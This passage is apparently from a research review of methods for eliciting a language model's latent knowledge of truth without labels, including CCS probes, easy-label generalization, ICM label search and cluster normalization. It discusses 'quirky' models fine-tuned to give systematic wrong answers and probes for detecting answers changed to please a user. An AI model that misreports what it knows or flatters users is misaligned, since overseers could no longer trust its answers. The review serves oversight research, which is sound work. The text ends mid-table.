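Unlike the CCS experiments, those in Hase and colleagues' paper require a definition of difficulty. Hase and colleagues used seven measures. Six are human measures: school grade, expert rating, the cognitive skill required, question length, answer length and number of reasoning steps. The seventh is how hard the question is for models to learn, tested with increasing amounts of training data. The measures correlate only weakly with one another, but accuracy falls as difficulty rises on every one.

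The test questions came from four collections: ARC (school science), MMLU (here, high-school and college science, mathematics and computing), StrategyQA (trivia that requires combining facts) and GSM8K. The researchers taught the models by few-shot prompting, by training a linear probe on frozen activations, and by QLoRA, a low-memory form of fine-tuning. The probes and the fine-tuning used only 160 labeled questions. The researchers mainly used the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, with checks on smaller versions and on Qwen-72B and Mixtral 8x7B, both from late 2023.

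Their measure is the share of the supervision gap that easy labels recover:

(accuracy after easy training − zero-shot accuracy) / (accuracy after hard training − zero-shot accuracy),

with all three accuracies measured on hard questions. If zero-shot prompting gets 50%, easy examples 58% and hard examples 60%, easy labels recover 80% of the gap. With few-shot prompting, Llama 2 recovered between 70% and 100% on all six human measures. On ARC and MMLU it made no difference whether the examples were easy or hard. The share was also close to 100% on MMLU for all three sizes of Llama 2, from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

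One possible explanation is that the examples teach only the answer format. Hase and colleagues tested this with trivially simple questions in the right format and found that the difficulty of the examples still affected accuracy, so format does not fully explain the result. They could not rule out that the models had seen the test questions, with answers, in pretraining. If so, the easy examples may have led the models to recall memorized answers rather than judge new problems.

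Easy labels did less well in two cases. Models fine-tuned on easy GSM8K problems did worse on hard ones than models fine-tuned on hard problems, although the two groups did equally well on problems of all levels together. Easy labels also helped less when they were much easier than the test questions. On college science questions, few-shot examples from eighth-grade science recovered 74% of the gap, and third-grade examples recovered 57%. Even the third-grade examples were multiple-choice science questions, so the difference between number comparisons and word problems is probably larger than any in this study.

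Hard labels are not always the right upper reference. Hase and colleagues corrupted 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones, error rates they consider plausible for expert questions, and a linear probe on MMLU did better with the easy labels. When nobody can label the hard items, the baseline for a combined method is training on easy labels, and the hard-label result is only a guide to what the model could do.

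The lower reference was zero-shot prompting, not a consistency method, so we can't tell from the 70% to 100% range how much of the same gap CCS would have closed without any labels.

### Both kinds of probe on models that answer wrongly

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made that comparison in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. EleutherAI later tried VINC-S on their benchmark, which uses models that answer correctly for "Alice" and make systematic errors for "Bob". The errors are meant to look like plausible mistakes. In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high. In a task about whether one sentence implies another, he goes by whether the second sentence contains a word like "not" or "never". They fine-tuned eight base models, all released in 2023 (six sizes of Pythia, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B), separately on each of 12 datasets,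 producing 96 quirky models.

The most demanding test, which EleutherAI also used, trains probes on Alice's easy questions and tests them on Bob's hard ones. The easy questions are the easiest quarter of each dataset, and the hard ones are the hardest quarter. The measure of difficulty varies by dataset, for example the size of the numbers in a sum or the obscurity of a city.

They scored each probe by how much of the gap between two AUROCs it recovered. The lower AUROC, 0.53 on average when scored against the truth, comes from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers. The higher one, 0.87, comes from a probe trained on correct labels for Alice's hard questions. The AUROCs in the last column follow from these two figures.

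| Probe | Share of gap recovered | Approximate AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 75% | 0.79 |
| Difference of averages on contrast pairs | 72% | 0.77 |
| Difference of averages, no pairs | 69% | 0.76 |
| Logistic regression, no pairs | 68% | 0.76 |
| Linear discriminant analysis, no pairs | 60% | 0.73 |
| CCS, trained on Alice's easy questions | 54% | 0.71 |
| Principal-component probe, trained on Alice's easy questions | 54% | 0.71 |
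| Principal-component probe, trained on all questions | 36% | 0.65 |
| CCS, trained on all questions | 15% | 0.58 |

Logistic regression is the usual supervised linear probe, and linear discriminant analysis is a variant that also accounts for the spread of the activations. All five supervised probes beat both unsupervised ones. The results vary a lot around the averages, and on two datasets the gap was so small that the shares of it mean little.

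The last two rows matter most for a combined method. Unlabeled data is meant to allow training on the hard questions directly, but here that made the probes much worse, even though the researchers used correct labels to choose the sign. Mallen and colleagues concluded that the two methods "do not benefit directly from being unsupervised". Perhaps the larger set contained more kinds of variation that the probes could pick up instead of truth. The prompt also mattered. On Mistral 7B, when every prompt ended with a question about whether the statement was factually correct, the principal-component probe recovered 67% of the gap after training on all questions and 64% after training on the easy ones.

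#### The layer

Probes in the middle layers tended to predict the true answer whether the prompt named Alice or Bob. In later layers, supervised probes sometimes matched the model's output instead, which was wrong on Bob's examples. Training only on Alice's examples doesn't determine which of the two a probe learns to predict, because the truth and the model's output are the same for Alice.

Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer that was nearly as informative as the best one. They measured how far each layer's AUROC rose above 0.5 on held-out questions of the training type, and took the first layer whose margin was at least 95% of the best layer's. If the best layer's AUROC is 0.95, for instance, the rule picks the first layer with an AUROC of at least 0.9275. The rule needs only easy labels, so a combined method could use it too.

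Roger had found a related effect in GPT-J. When he added a distracting phrase such as "That's right!" after the answer, CCS became much less accurate on the last layer but did better eight layers earlier. The last layer of a model like GPT-J mostly serves to predict the next token, and the truth of the preceding statement may not help with that.

#### Errors that differ

Mallen and colleagues note that a probe can be useful even if it is no more accurate than other sources of answers, as long as its errors differ from theirs. Suppose two sources each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of the questions, and where they agree they are right 94% of the time. The answers to the other 32% are suspect. If they make the same errors, they always agree and are right 80% of the time, so the second source adds no information.

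By this reasoning, CCS could improve on an easy-label probe despite its lower AUROC. CCS and the principal-component probe rarely followed Bob's answers, even in the layers where supervised probes did, so the two kinds of probe may fail on different questions. Checking this would require counting the questions on which both are wrong, because average recovery figures don't show that overlap.

### Do truth directions carry over between tasks?

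Marks and Tegmark's probes give encouraging evidence that they do. Trained on "larger than" and "smaller than" sentences, they classified statements about Spanish-to-English translation with 97% accuracy in both the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checks whether the wording alone could explain this by training a classifier on the words of the sentences, without a language model. The classifier scored 49% on the translations, so the probes' success must come from the activations.

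Probes trained only on "larger than" sentences correctly classified 7% of "smaller than" sentences in the smaller model, where the two forms have opposite truth directions, and 55% in the larger model. An easy set should therefore contain both forms, which takes no extra effort.

Translations and comparisons each take a single step to check. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, varied the number of steps. They tested four instruction-tuned models from 2024, in the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, on statements ranging from "The city of Paris is in France" to sums with three operations and counts over lists of cities. Probes trained on simple facts transferred to negated facts in the middle layers, but in layers 4 to 10 of the main model they got the negated statements almost entirely backwards. Transfer was much worse for statements that took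 a few more steps of reasoning.

Truth also became readable in the early to middle layers for simple facts but much later for arithmetic. This may cause trouble for the rule of taking the earliest informative layer. If a number comparison is readable at an early layer, the rule could select a layer where the model hasn't yet worked out whether a solution to a word problem is sound.

Other researchers disagree about whether more varied training labels solve the problem. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) compares probes on seven datasets, finds that their directions are nearly at right angles, and reports that training on a mixture of tasks did not fix transfer. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), however, reports that training on more than one dataset raised transfer in all five instruction-tuned models it tested, by 23 to 42 points in the examples it gives.

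Both could be right if the result depends on how closely the training mixture resembles the target. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that probes transferred well among five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. The same probes scored an AUROC of only about 0.55 at detecting when Llama 3.3 70B changed its answer to please a user. A probe trained on all the domains did well on each of them, so a general direction exists. But that probe was trained with labels from the domains it was tested on, and a set of easy labels doesn't include those.

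*The Confidence Manifold* contains a clue about the cause. A probe trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on a dataset of hallucinated answers. A probe trained on the hallucination dataset itself scored 0.99, and its direction was almost unrelated to the first probe's. The activations therefore contained the information, but the transferred probe used the wrong direction. Unlabeled hard data might correct this kind of error, since it reveals which directions matter on the new task, but the paper uses labeled data.

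Ying and colleagues also found that transfer to answers that please the user was better before post-training. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the AUROC was 0.74 for the pretrained model and 0.62 for the chat model. This supports Canavan and colleagues' use of pretrained models, though 0.74 is still weak.

The age of the models limits all these results. Researchers have run CCS on models newer than the original six, including Llama 2 and Llama 3. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, ran CCS-style probes on 16 models, among them Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, but used them to separate harmful statements from safe ones rather than to answer questions. The newest model in any of the probing results above is Llama 3.3, from December 2024.

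### How much room is left for a combined method

The three main studies leave different amounts of room:

| Study | Without labels | Easy labels only | With hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues (accuracy) | 71.2% | not tested | 83.7% |
| Hase and colleagues (share of gap) | 0%, by definition | 70–100% | 100% |
| Mallen and colleagues (AUROC) | 0.71 at best | 0.79 | 0.87 |

The 12.5 points in the first row are an upper estimate of what a combined method could add, because easy labels alone might provide some of that gain. In Hase and colleagues' main experiments, training on easy labels leaves at most 30% of the gap, and none of it on ARC and MMLU. In the quirky models, a combined probe could improve on the best easy-label probe by at most about 0.08 AUROC. On statements about cities, translations and number comparisons, CCS already reaches 99% or more, so a combined method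 can do little more than match it.

None of the reference results is a strict limit. The supervised probes learned from a few hundred or a few thousand labels, and a method that also used a large unlabeled set could in principle outperform them. Still, a gain of one or two points on these datasets would be hard to distinguish from the effect of rewording the prompt, which moved CCS by about 3 points. The most promising tests are tasks like COPA and RTE, where the truth is present but not the most salient feature, and pairs of tasks that differ greatly in difficulty or format, where easy labels alone transfer poorly.

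## Experiments with label search on standard datasets

On the usual benchmarks, searching for coherent labels works about as well as training on golden labels, so trusted labels can add little. Much simpler methods also perform nearly as well, which suggests that these benchmarks are not demanding. Labels help more when there are tens of thousands of them, or when the task depends on something the model could not have learned in pretraining.

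### ICM against golden labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM mainly on three tasks, which they turned into true-or-false questions: whether a solution to a GSM8K math problem is correct, whether an answer to a TruthfulQA question that invites a misconception is correct, and whether one chatbot response in Alpaca is more helpful and harmless than another. ICM labeled between 2,048 and 2,560 training items per task. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained Llama 3.1 model on those labels and measured its accuracy on held-out items, using the 8-billion-parameter version for GSM8K and the 70-billion-parameter version for the other two. For another task, guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote, they put ICM's labels into the prompt as examples instead of fine-tuning on them.

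| Task | Zero-shot | CCS | ICM | Trained or prompted with outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K grading | 48% | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (golden) |
| TruthfulQA | 60% | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (golden) |
| Alpaca | 50% | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (human) |
| Author's gender | about 65% | not tested | 79.7% | 80.5% (golden) |

On the three tasks where the table includes golden labels, ICM is about one point behind them. On TruthfulQA, one point is about 10 of the 1,000 test items, and accuracy varied by up to a point between runs. So a combined method that matched golden labels would be hard to tell apart from ICM alone. The TruthfulQA figure may also be inflated, because the consistency rule for that dataset came from the answer key.

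On Alpaca, ICM beat human labels by 2.5 points. Each human label in the training set came from one annotator, while each test answer came from a majority vote of four, so the human-label baseline was trained on noisier labels than those used to test it. Wen and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on labels from GPT-4o, a post-trained commercial model. ICM's labels gave better results on every task, by 9 points on TruthfulQA and 2 to 3 points on the others.

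The CCS column reports the best layer and the better of the two signs, which favors CCS. Even so, the gap of 10 to 28 points doesn't cleanly compare the two objectives, because the CCS results come from a linear probe and the ICM results from a fine-tuned model. Shrivastava and colleagues built a probe that imitates mutual predictability, and it did about as well as CCS on several other datasets and often came close to a supervised probe.

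### What matters besides accurate labels

Wen and colleagues tested whether the models simply tolerate wrong labels on these tasks. They randomly corrupted golden labels until the accuracy matched ICM's exactly. Few-shot prompts built from the corrupted labels did substantially worse than prompts built from ICM's labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task better, so the errors in them obscure the rule less.

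Mahbub and colleagues found the same pattern with survey questions about values, though the size of the effect is uncertain. On questions about what people in different countries think, coherent labels beat equally accurate ones by about eight points according to the main text, but by about five according to the averages in the appendix.

This result is both encouraging and worrying for a combined method, because a model would probably learn just as easily from labels that consistently follow a wrong feature, such as agreement with a professor.

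The logical rules mattered more on some tasks than others. Without them, ICM almost always gave every Alpaca comparison the same label. On TruthfulQA this rarely happened, and accuracy fell only moderately.

ICM also needs a capable model. On TruthfulQA, it did moderately worse than golden labels with the 8-billion-parameter Llama and matched them with the 70-billion-parameter one. Mahbub and colleagues tested six models on four datasets. With the smallest, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3, ICM's examples produced worse predictions than zero-shot prompting on three of the four datasets.

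### Starting the search from golden labels

Wen and colleagues came closest to adding trusted labels in an experiment on how the search begins. They started the search with the usual random labels, with golden labels, or with labels that were all wrong, then measured the accuracy of few-shot prompts built from the resulting labeled set. The experiment used TruthfulQA and the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

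Golden and random starts gave about the same average accuracy, although results from random starts varied slightly more. Starting from entirely wrong labels lowered accuracy moderately but did not make the search collapse. Wen and colleagues attribute this to repeated relabeling, with about 2.5 attempts per item on TruthfulQA.

The experiment does not test fixed easy labels. The golden labels came from TruthfulQA itself, so they were no easier than the rest of the task, and the search could change them at any later step. TruthfulQA also has no deliberately added alternative to the correct labeling. The search recovered from wrong labels, which suggests that the model strongly preferred the correct labeling to its reversal. If so, eight correct labels would add little to what the search would find without them. They might help more on the math problems with a professor's opinion, where the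 search could settle on either of two coherent labelings.

### Random labels and simple bootstrapping

Shrivastava and colleagues tested their simpler methods on the same datasets and compared them by the share of the gap each closes between zero-shot prompting and prompting with many golden examples.

The weakest method puts two randomly labeled training items in the prompt. This alone closed between 53% and 93% of the gap, depending on the dataset. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label came within one point of golden examples. The improvement must come from showing the model the task and the form of the answer.

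A flaw in the original prompts may have widened the gap. They ended with a space, and Llama's tokens usually include the space before a word, so a bare space at the end of a text is mostly followed by a number. Given "The capital of France is" plus a space, the model continued with a distance in kilometers instead of "Paris". Removing the space improved zero-shot accuracy a little and random few-shot accuracy more. The zero-shot accuracies in the table above are therefore probably too low, and ICM's may be too.

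Random labels did not work well on every task. On GSM8K, accuracy with random labels peaked at about 61% with four examples, while golden labels reached about 68% with sixteen. On the gender task, random labels did much worse than zero-shot prompting. Bootstrapping, which reuses the model's predictions as examples for the next round, closed most of these gaps. It matched golden examples on the gender task after one round, but accuracy on GSM8K improved little until the second round.

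Shrivastava and colleagues found that bootstrapping and logical consistency helped most. With prompting, the two together closed 83% to 100% of the gap. With fine-tuning, they closed 91% to 99% of the gap to fine-tuning on golden labels. On Alpaca and GSM8K, fine-tuning on zero-shot predictions that had only been made consistent was almost as good as fine-tuning on golden labels.

Choosing the most confident predictions as examples added little. The reason for trying this was that ICM might work by labeling easy items first and using them to label harder ones. On TruthfulQA, the most confident quarter of the zero-shot predictions was much more accurate than average, and choosing examples from it helped in the first round. On GSM8K and Alpaca, confident predictions were only slightly more accurate than others, and after further rounds the advantage mostly disappeared.

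This is relevant to easy labels because confident predictions are a natural unsupervised substitute for them. Trusted labels would be more accurate than the confident predictions on GSM8K and Alpaca. But if ordinary bootstrapping already comes close to golden examples there, starting from trusted labels can improve the result by only a few points.

### A search that goes wrong without warning

Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce ICM's results with its published code, although Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings were the same. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labeled all 256 items. On the gender task, it reached about 65%, then slowly fell to about 60%. Other researchers reported similar trouble. Wen and colleagues repeated their experiments on several datasets, reran the algorithm on files with the answers removed,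 and had a co-author replicate the findings with separate code on a Claude 3.5 Haiku base model.

Stopping the Alpaca search at its peak would have given good labels, but finding the peak requires labels to measure accuracy, so Shrivastava and colleagues considered it unfair to report the best point. A researcher could set aside 50 trusted easy comparisons, such as a sensible reply against an irrelevant one, keep them out of the search, and check at intervals how well prompts built from the current labels answer them. If accuracy on these comparisons also fell from 75% to 46%, the drop would be about three times the sampling error. Nobody appears to have tried this. The check would detect a general collapse but not a gradual shift towards a feature that is absent from the easy comparisons.

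### When task labels pull ahead

Nearly all these results come from training sets of about 2,000 items. GSM8K and Alpaca contain more than ten times as many, so Shrivastava and colleagues repeated their comparisons with about 30,000 items. Fine-tuning on golden labels gained about 10 points. The unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing, and some collapsed to between 50% and 55% within one or two passes over the data. Fixing one set of machine-made labels in advance prevented the collapse but brought no improvement over the small training set. The researchers did not run ICM at this size.

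Their explanation is that the model learns something new from 30,000 golden labels, whereas the unsupervised methods only bring out what it already knows. If so, a handful of number comparisons would not close this gap either, because they can indicate which of the model's concepts a researcher wants but can't make the model better at grading solutions.

Wen and colleagues saw a similar limit when they used ICM to train reward models. They trained the reward models on pairs of responses labeled by either ICM or people, and tested them on RewardBench, a collection of pairs in which the better response is known. With 5,000 unlabeled pairs, ICM's average accuracy was 0.69 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0.79 for the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet.

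The comparison with human labels depended on how many there were:

- Against 512 human labels, ICM with 5,000 unlabeled pairs won clearly. Wen and colleagues put its advantage at 15.2% for Haiku and 6% for Sonnet.
- Against 5,000 human labels, ICM was slightly ahead with Haiku but behind on average with Sonnet.

On two difficult parts of the test, one with subtle chat comparisons and one with math, most of the reward models performed close to chance. Only Sonnet trained on 5,000 human labels did much better, with an accuracy of 0.66.

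Anthropic first announced ICM with results only for Haiku, where the unsupervised reward model outperformed the human-supervised one. The later Sonnet result shows that this advantage does not always carry over to a stronger model.

Wen and colleagues also trained two Sonnet assistants by reinforcement learning, one with each kind of reward model. A production reward model based on Claude 4 Opus gave the two about the same average score. The assistant trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on math and code. They suspect that the human labels were of higher quality on tasks with clear right answers. If so, math and code would be sensible places to add trusted labels, since people can verify many simple items in both.

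A researcher could use the data from the reward-model experiment to test a combined method by training on the 512 human labels and the 5,000 unlabeled pairs together and comparing the result with training on each source alone. Wen and colleagues report only the separate results. Because the human labels covered the same task as the unlabeled pairs, even this test would not measure generalization from easy items to hard ones.

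### Moral judgments

Pretrained models plainly have a concept of correctness in math, but it is less certain that they have one for moral judgments. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei) applied ICM to moral judgments, using four open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and samples from two collections of human judgments, Norm Bank and ETHICS. Norm Bank covers everyday conduct, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. ICM's labels agreed with the human ones at least 81% of the time with every model.

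On ETHICS, the results depended on the kind of judgment. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama, accuracy rose from 65% to 86% on commonsense morality, but only from 52% to 60% on utilitarian questions, which ask which of two experiences is more pleasant. With the 70-billion-parameter version, the utilitarian score rose from 76% to 82%. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the weighing of consequences. The intended distinction may also be less salient, in which case a few labeled examples might help, but the researchers did not test this.

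Fine-tuning on ICM's labels matched or slightly beat fine-tuning on human labels in most comparisons. However, the two conditions differ in more than the labels. Alizadeh and colleagues describe the human-label baseline as a fine-tuned chat model and the ICM version as a fine-tuned pretrained model.

Their test of social bias shows how hard it can be to recognize a degenerate solution. It uses 8,094 statements that attribute a human right to a group of people, and a model fails when it does not affirm the right. Pretrained models failed on 11.97% of the statements, chat models on 9.85%, and ICM on 4.1%. Since the expected answer is always "True", a search that labeled everything "True" would have no failures. ICM's lower rate may reflect better judgment or a tendency to give every item the same label. Adding some statements known to be false would separate the two explanations.

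### The poem task: a preference the model cannot know

Wen and colleagues also built a task on which ICM should fail. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems and kept the pairs in which exactly one poem mentioned the sun. The imagined rater always prefers that poem, but the prompt only asks which poem is better. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama, ICM did no better than guessing.

A stronger model or a longer search would not fix this. ICM's labels depend on the model, the prompt and the poems, and none of these contains information about the rater's taste. For a second rater who always prefers the poem without the sun, ICM would receive the same poems and prompt, so it would return the same labels. If those labels agreed with the first rater on 70% of the pairs, they would agree with the second on 30%. Averaged over the two raters, accuracy is 50% whatever labels ICM produces. Qiu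 and colleagues make the general point that the supervision in coherence methods comes from what the model learned in pretraining, and one person's private liking for poems about the sun is not part of that.

A few labels from the rater would supply the missing information. One label is enough to tell the two imagined raters apart, and by the earlier formula about 15 would usually identify the rater's preference among 256 unrelated ones. This is an inference, since no published experiment appears to have repeated the poem task with trusted labels. It also assumes that the model would notice the word "sun" among the many differences between two poems.

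The labels would have to be about poems, because number comparisons, however many there are, give no information about anyone's taste. The rater can judge any pair at a glance, so the task is not hard for people in the way that grading advanced math is. It shows what labels add when the rater can apply the concept but the researcher has not specified it.

### Fixed labels for opinions the model does not know

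Mahbub and colleagues tested this on a real task by holding a few human labels fixed while ICM inferred a country's opinions. Averaged over countries, ICM did not need the human labels. Its own labels gave 71.7% accuracy on new questions, compared with 71.2% for golden labels and 63.9% for zero-shot prompting. Unlike in Shrivastava and colleagues' experiments, random labels were not a good substitute. They gave 61.4%, probably because an example of the answer format gives the model no information about what people in a particular country think.

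The researchers then added four human labels for each of three countries, one from each quarter of the data. They compared three ways of choosing the questions: those whose labels ICM found least predictable, those on which a few-shot prompt was least confident (called active learning), and a random choice. The accuracy on new questions was:

| Country | Least predictable | Active learning | Random choice |
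|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 76% | 72% | 61% |
| Indonesia | 61% | 54% | 54% |
| Nigeria | 70% | 37% | 42% |

For Nigeria, the labels chosen by ICM raised accuracy by 33 points over the search without labels. Coherence fell, as expected when fixed labels rule out solutions the model would otherwise score higher. So a very small number of labels can redirect a search, at least when they are for the right questions.

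The size of the gains is doubtful for several reasons. Mahbub and colleagues describe the three countries in one place as those with the lowest initial accuracy and in another as those with statistically significant differences, and choosing them either way favors large gains. All the searches used the same random seed. When the questions were chosen at random, ICM's labels for Nigeria were 79% accurate, but prompts built from them were right on only 42% of new questions, which suggests that the outcome is unstable.

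The experiment also lacks a run with the human labels alone in the prompt, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from combining them with the search.

### Semi-supervised chain-of-thought learning

A more recent method comes closer in name to a combination of labeled and unlabeled questions. He, Liu and Sanchez (2026), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision*, start from a small labeled set and a larger unlabeled one, and use the model's agreement with itself to choose which of its own solutions to trust. A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer. The method works as follows:

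1. Sample K chains of thought for each unlabeled question and group them by final answer.
2. Measure how much the answers disagree, using H = −(1/log K) Σ p log p, where p is the share of chains that reach a given answer.
3. If H is below a threshold, keep the majority answer and one chain that leads to it.
4. Put some of the kept solutions into the prompt as worked examples for new questions.

With three chains, H is 0 if all agree, 0.58 if two agree, and 1 if all differ. A low value guarantees that most chains agree, but He and colleagues acknowledge that those chains can still be wrong because a model can repeat the same mistake.

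They tested this on small samples of four sets of math questions, with 10% of each sample labeled:

| Dataset | Questions | Plain chain of thought | Majority of several chains | Their method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 50 | 88% | 86% | 86% |
| SVAMP | 100 | 90% | 91% | 92% |
| GSM8K | 100 | 89% | 89% | 90% |
| MultiArith | 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Between 91% and 100% of the answers the filter kept were correct. But the method beat plain chain-of-thought prompting by only two questions on SVAMP and one on GSM8K, and it did worse by one question on AQuA. In a separate comparison of ways to choose the examples, the method scored 84% on AQuA instead of 86%, so differences this small may well be noise. He and colleagues call the experiments pilots and do not claim a significant improvement.

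They report no baseline that uses only the labels and no run that uses only the unlabeled questions. They write that labeled questions can supply verified examples, but their published algorithm takes all its examples from unlabeled questions. The labeled 10% may therefore have played no part in the results, which would make the measured method unsupervised. Testing the combination would take three runs on the same test questions, with examples from the labeled set in one, the unlabeled set in another, and both in the third.

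## Stress tests with misleading features, skewed data and unanswerable questions

Standard datasets suit consistency methods because about half of the items are true, every item has a right answer, and correctness is often the most prominent difference between items. Researchers have therefore built test sets that lack one of these properties. In 2023, Farquhar and colleagues added misleading features to ordinary questions, and unsupervised probes often detected those features instead of the truth. In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues ran unsupervised, easy-label and combined methods on the same data, which is apparently the only published comparison of all three. The combined methods did not reliably beat the others, and on one dataset they did clearly worse than easy labels alone.

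### Random words and a character's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues used three models: Chinchilla, a pretrained model with 70 billion parameters; T5, with 11 billion; and a version of T5 fine-tuned to follow instructions. The tasks were judging whether a movie review is positive, answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, and picking the topic of a text. For each setting, they trained 50 CCS probes from different random starts and reported all of them, whereas Burns and colleagues kept only the run with the lowest loss. They also tested the principal-component probe and k-means, which sorts the pair differences into two clusters.

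In the simplest experiment, they added the word "Banana" to the end of half of the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the end of the rest. All the unsupervised methods predicted the sentiment of the reviews well on Chinchilla without the extra words, but their accuracy fell to 50%, the level of guessing, when the words were added. The principal-component probe and k-means sorted the reviews by the added word instead, and a substantial number of the CCS probes did so with 100% accuracy.

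Real data would not contain such words, so the next experiment used a character's opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies and gave her opinion of the review, which the researchers chose at random. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. On Chinchilla and T5, one mention of her opinion was enough to cause this. On the instruction-tuned model, the probes followed her opinion only when she repeated it several times in the prompt.

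A supervised probe trained on golden labels still found the right answers, although the researchers measured its accuracy on its own training data. So the activations contained the truth, but not as their most prominent feature. On the topic task with Chinchilla, however, the correct choice was more prominent than the last word, and both the principal-component probe and k-means picked it despite the extra words. On the same task with T5, the unsupervised methods did no better than guessing, while the supervised probe solved it.

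A third experiment left Alice's opinion unstated. The prompt showed Alice answering example questions about the topics of texts. She answered correctly except when the text was about a company, where she gave the wrong answer because she dislikes capitalism. Half of the test texts were about companies. On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies and mostly the right answer for other topics. The other unsupervised methods were much less affected, and the instruction-tuned model was not misled.

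Farquhar and colleagues also varied the prompt without planting a misleading feature. On TruthfulQA, telling Chinchilla to read each question literally and avoid common myths improved the accuracy of the unsupervised probes, especially the principal-component probe and k-means. Attributing these instructions to a "Professor Smith" made little difference. Without labels, a researcher would have no sound reason to prefer one of these prompts over another.

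### How a probe can follow a word and still be consistent

A commenter online questioned the random-word result. Both halves of a contrast pair end in the same word, so a probe that detects "Banana" gives them the same output. If both outputs are 0.9, the CCS loss is 1.45, far worse than the 0.25 for always answering 0.5, so CCS training should avoid such a probe.

One of the researchers replied that the probes had learned a different feature, which combines the last word with the proposed answer. The combination is an "exclusive or": its value for a given half depends on whether the word and the answer match in a fixed way. The readings of the two features are:

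| Last word | Detector for "Banana": "positive" half | Detector for "Banana": "negative" half | Combination: "positive" half | Combination: "negative" half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The combination gives opposite values to the two halves of every pair, so its CCS loss is zero. It classifies every review that ends in "Banana" as positive and every review that ends in "Shed" as negative, as in the theorem about arbitrary rules. Subtracting the group averages doesn't remove it, because it averages ½ over both the "positive" halves and the "negative" halves.

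The commenter accepted that such a probe would have a low loss but doubted that models represent such combinations along their own directions. He would have found this shocking as a general claim about language models, and he had never noticed it in his own plots of true and false statements. The researcher said that unpublished plots from their experiments supported the explanation, but called its wider application speculation. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* later gave the same explanation with a derivation, and cited evidence from 2024 that models do represent the exclusive or of unrelated features.

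The correct answer, like the distraction, is an exclusive or, because whether "positive" is the right label for a review depends on whether it matches the review's sentiment. A rule that removed every feature of this form would also remove the truth.

### Normalizing by cluster

The remedy in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* uses one difference between the two features. The last word is the same throughout a pair, but truth differs between the halves. The method works as follows:

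1. Average the activations of the two halves of each pair.
2. Sort these averages into clusters, using an algorithm that chooses the number of clusters itself.
3. Within each cluster, normalize the "yes" halves and the "no" halves separately, as CCS does for the whole dataset.
4. Train CCS or the principal-component probe on the result.

Every pair has one true half and one false half, so truth roughly cancels in the average and doesn't affect the clusters. The last word doesn't cancel, so the "Banana" reviews and the "Shed" reviews form separate clusters. Within the "Banana" cluster, the combination in the table is 1 for every "positive" half and 0 for every "negative" half, and subtracting the cluster's averages makes all these values zero. Sentiment varies within the cluster, so the subtraction doesn't remove it.

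The researchers repeated Farquhar and colleagues' experiments on movie reviews with Mistral 7B, a model from 2023. The accuracy on sentiment was:

| Planted feature | Probe | Usual normalization | Normalization by cluster | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random words | Principal component | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
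| Alice's opinion | Principal component | 68% | 69% | 85% |

Clustering helped in three of the four cases, though scores there were still 8 to 17 points below the supervised probe. It made almost no difference to the principal-component probe when the prompt stated Alice's opinion. It also didn't reduce sensitivity to prompt wording. On a set of true and false claims that includes common misconceptions, the principal-component probe scored 66% with the plain prompt and 79% with the instruction to read claims literally, whichever normalization the researchers used.

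These experiments also suggest that the original problem varies between models. On Mistral, most CCS probes failed to track the sentiment, but only a few tracked Alice's opinion instead. On other models, Alice's opinion often interfered with CCS, but less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. The result with Alice's dislike of companies did not replicate on any of three models, where CCS remained accurate with either normalization.

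Canavan and colleagues later tried the method on math problems with a professor's opinion, and it did not appreciably improve either CCS or the principal-component probe. They don't explain why. The method needs clusters that separate the problems where the professor agrees with one solution from those where he agrees with the other, and such clusters may not have formed. The professor names a different number in each problem, whereas "Banana" and "Shed" are fixed words at the very end of the prompt. The problem's topic or length may also influence the activations more than the professor's choice does.

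### Comparing unsupervised, easy-label and combined methods

Canavan and colleagues' comparison, which they released on February 23, 2026, used two pretrained models from 2024, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and with 70 billion parameters. All the methods judge a statement immediately, without written reasoning. Trained probes learn from the hard set, from number comparisons with known answers, or from both:

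| Method | Unlabeled hard items | Easy labels |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | no | no |
| Few-shot prompt with random labels | yes | no |
| Random probe | no | no |
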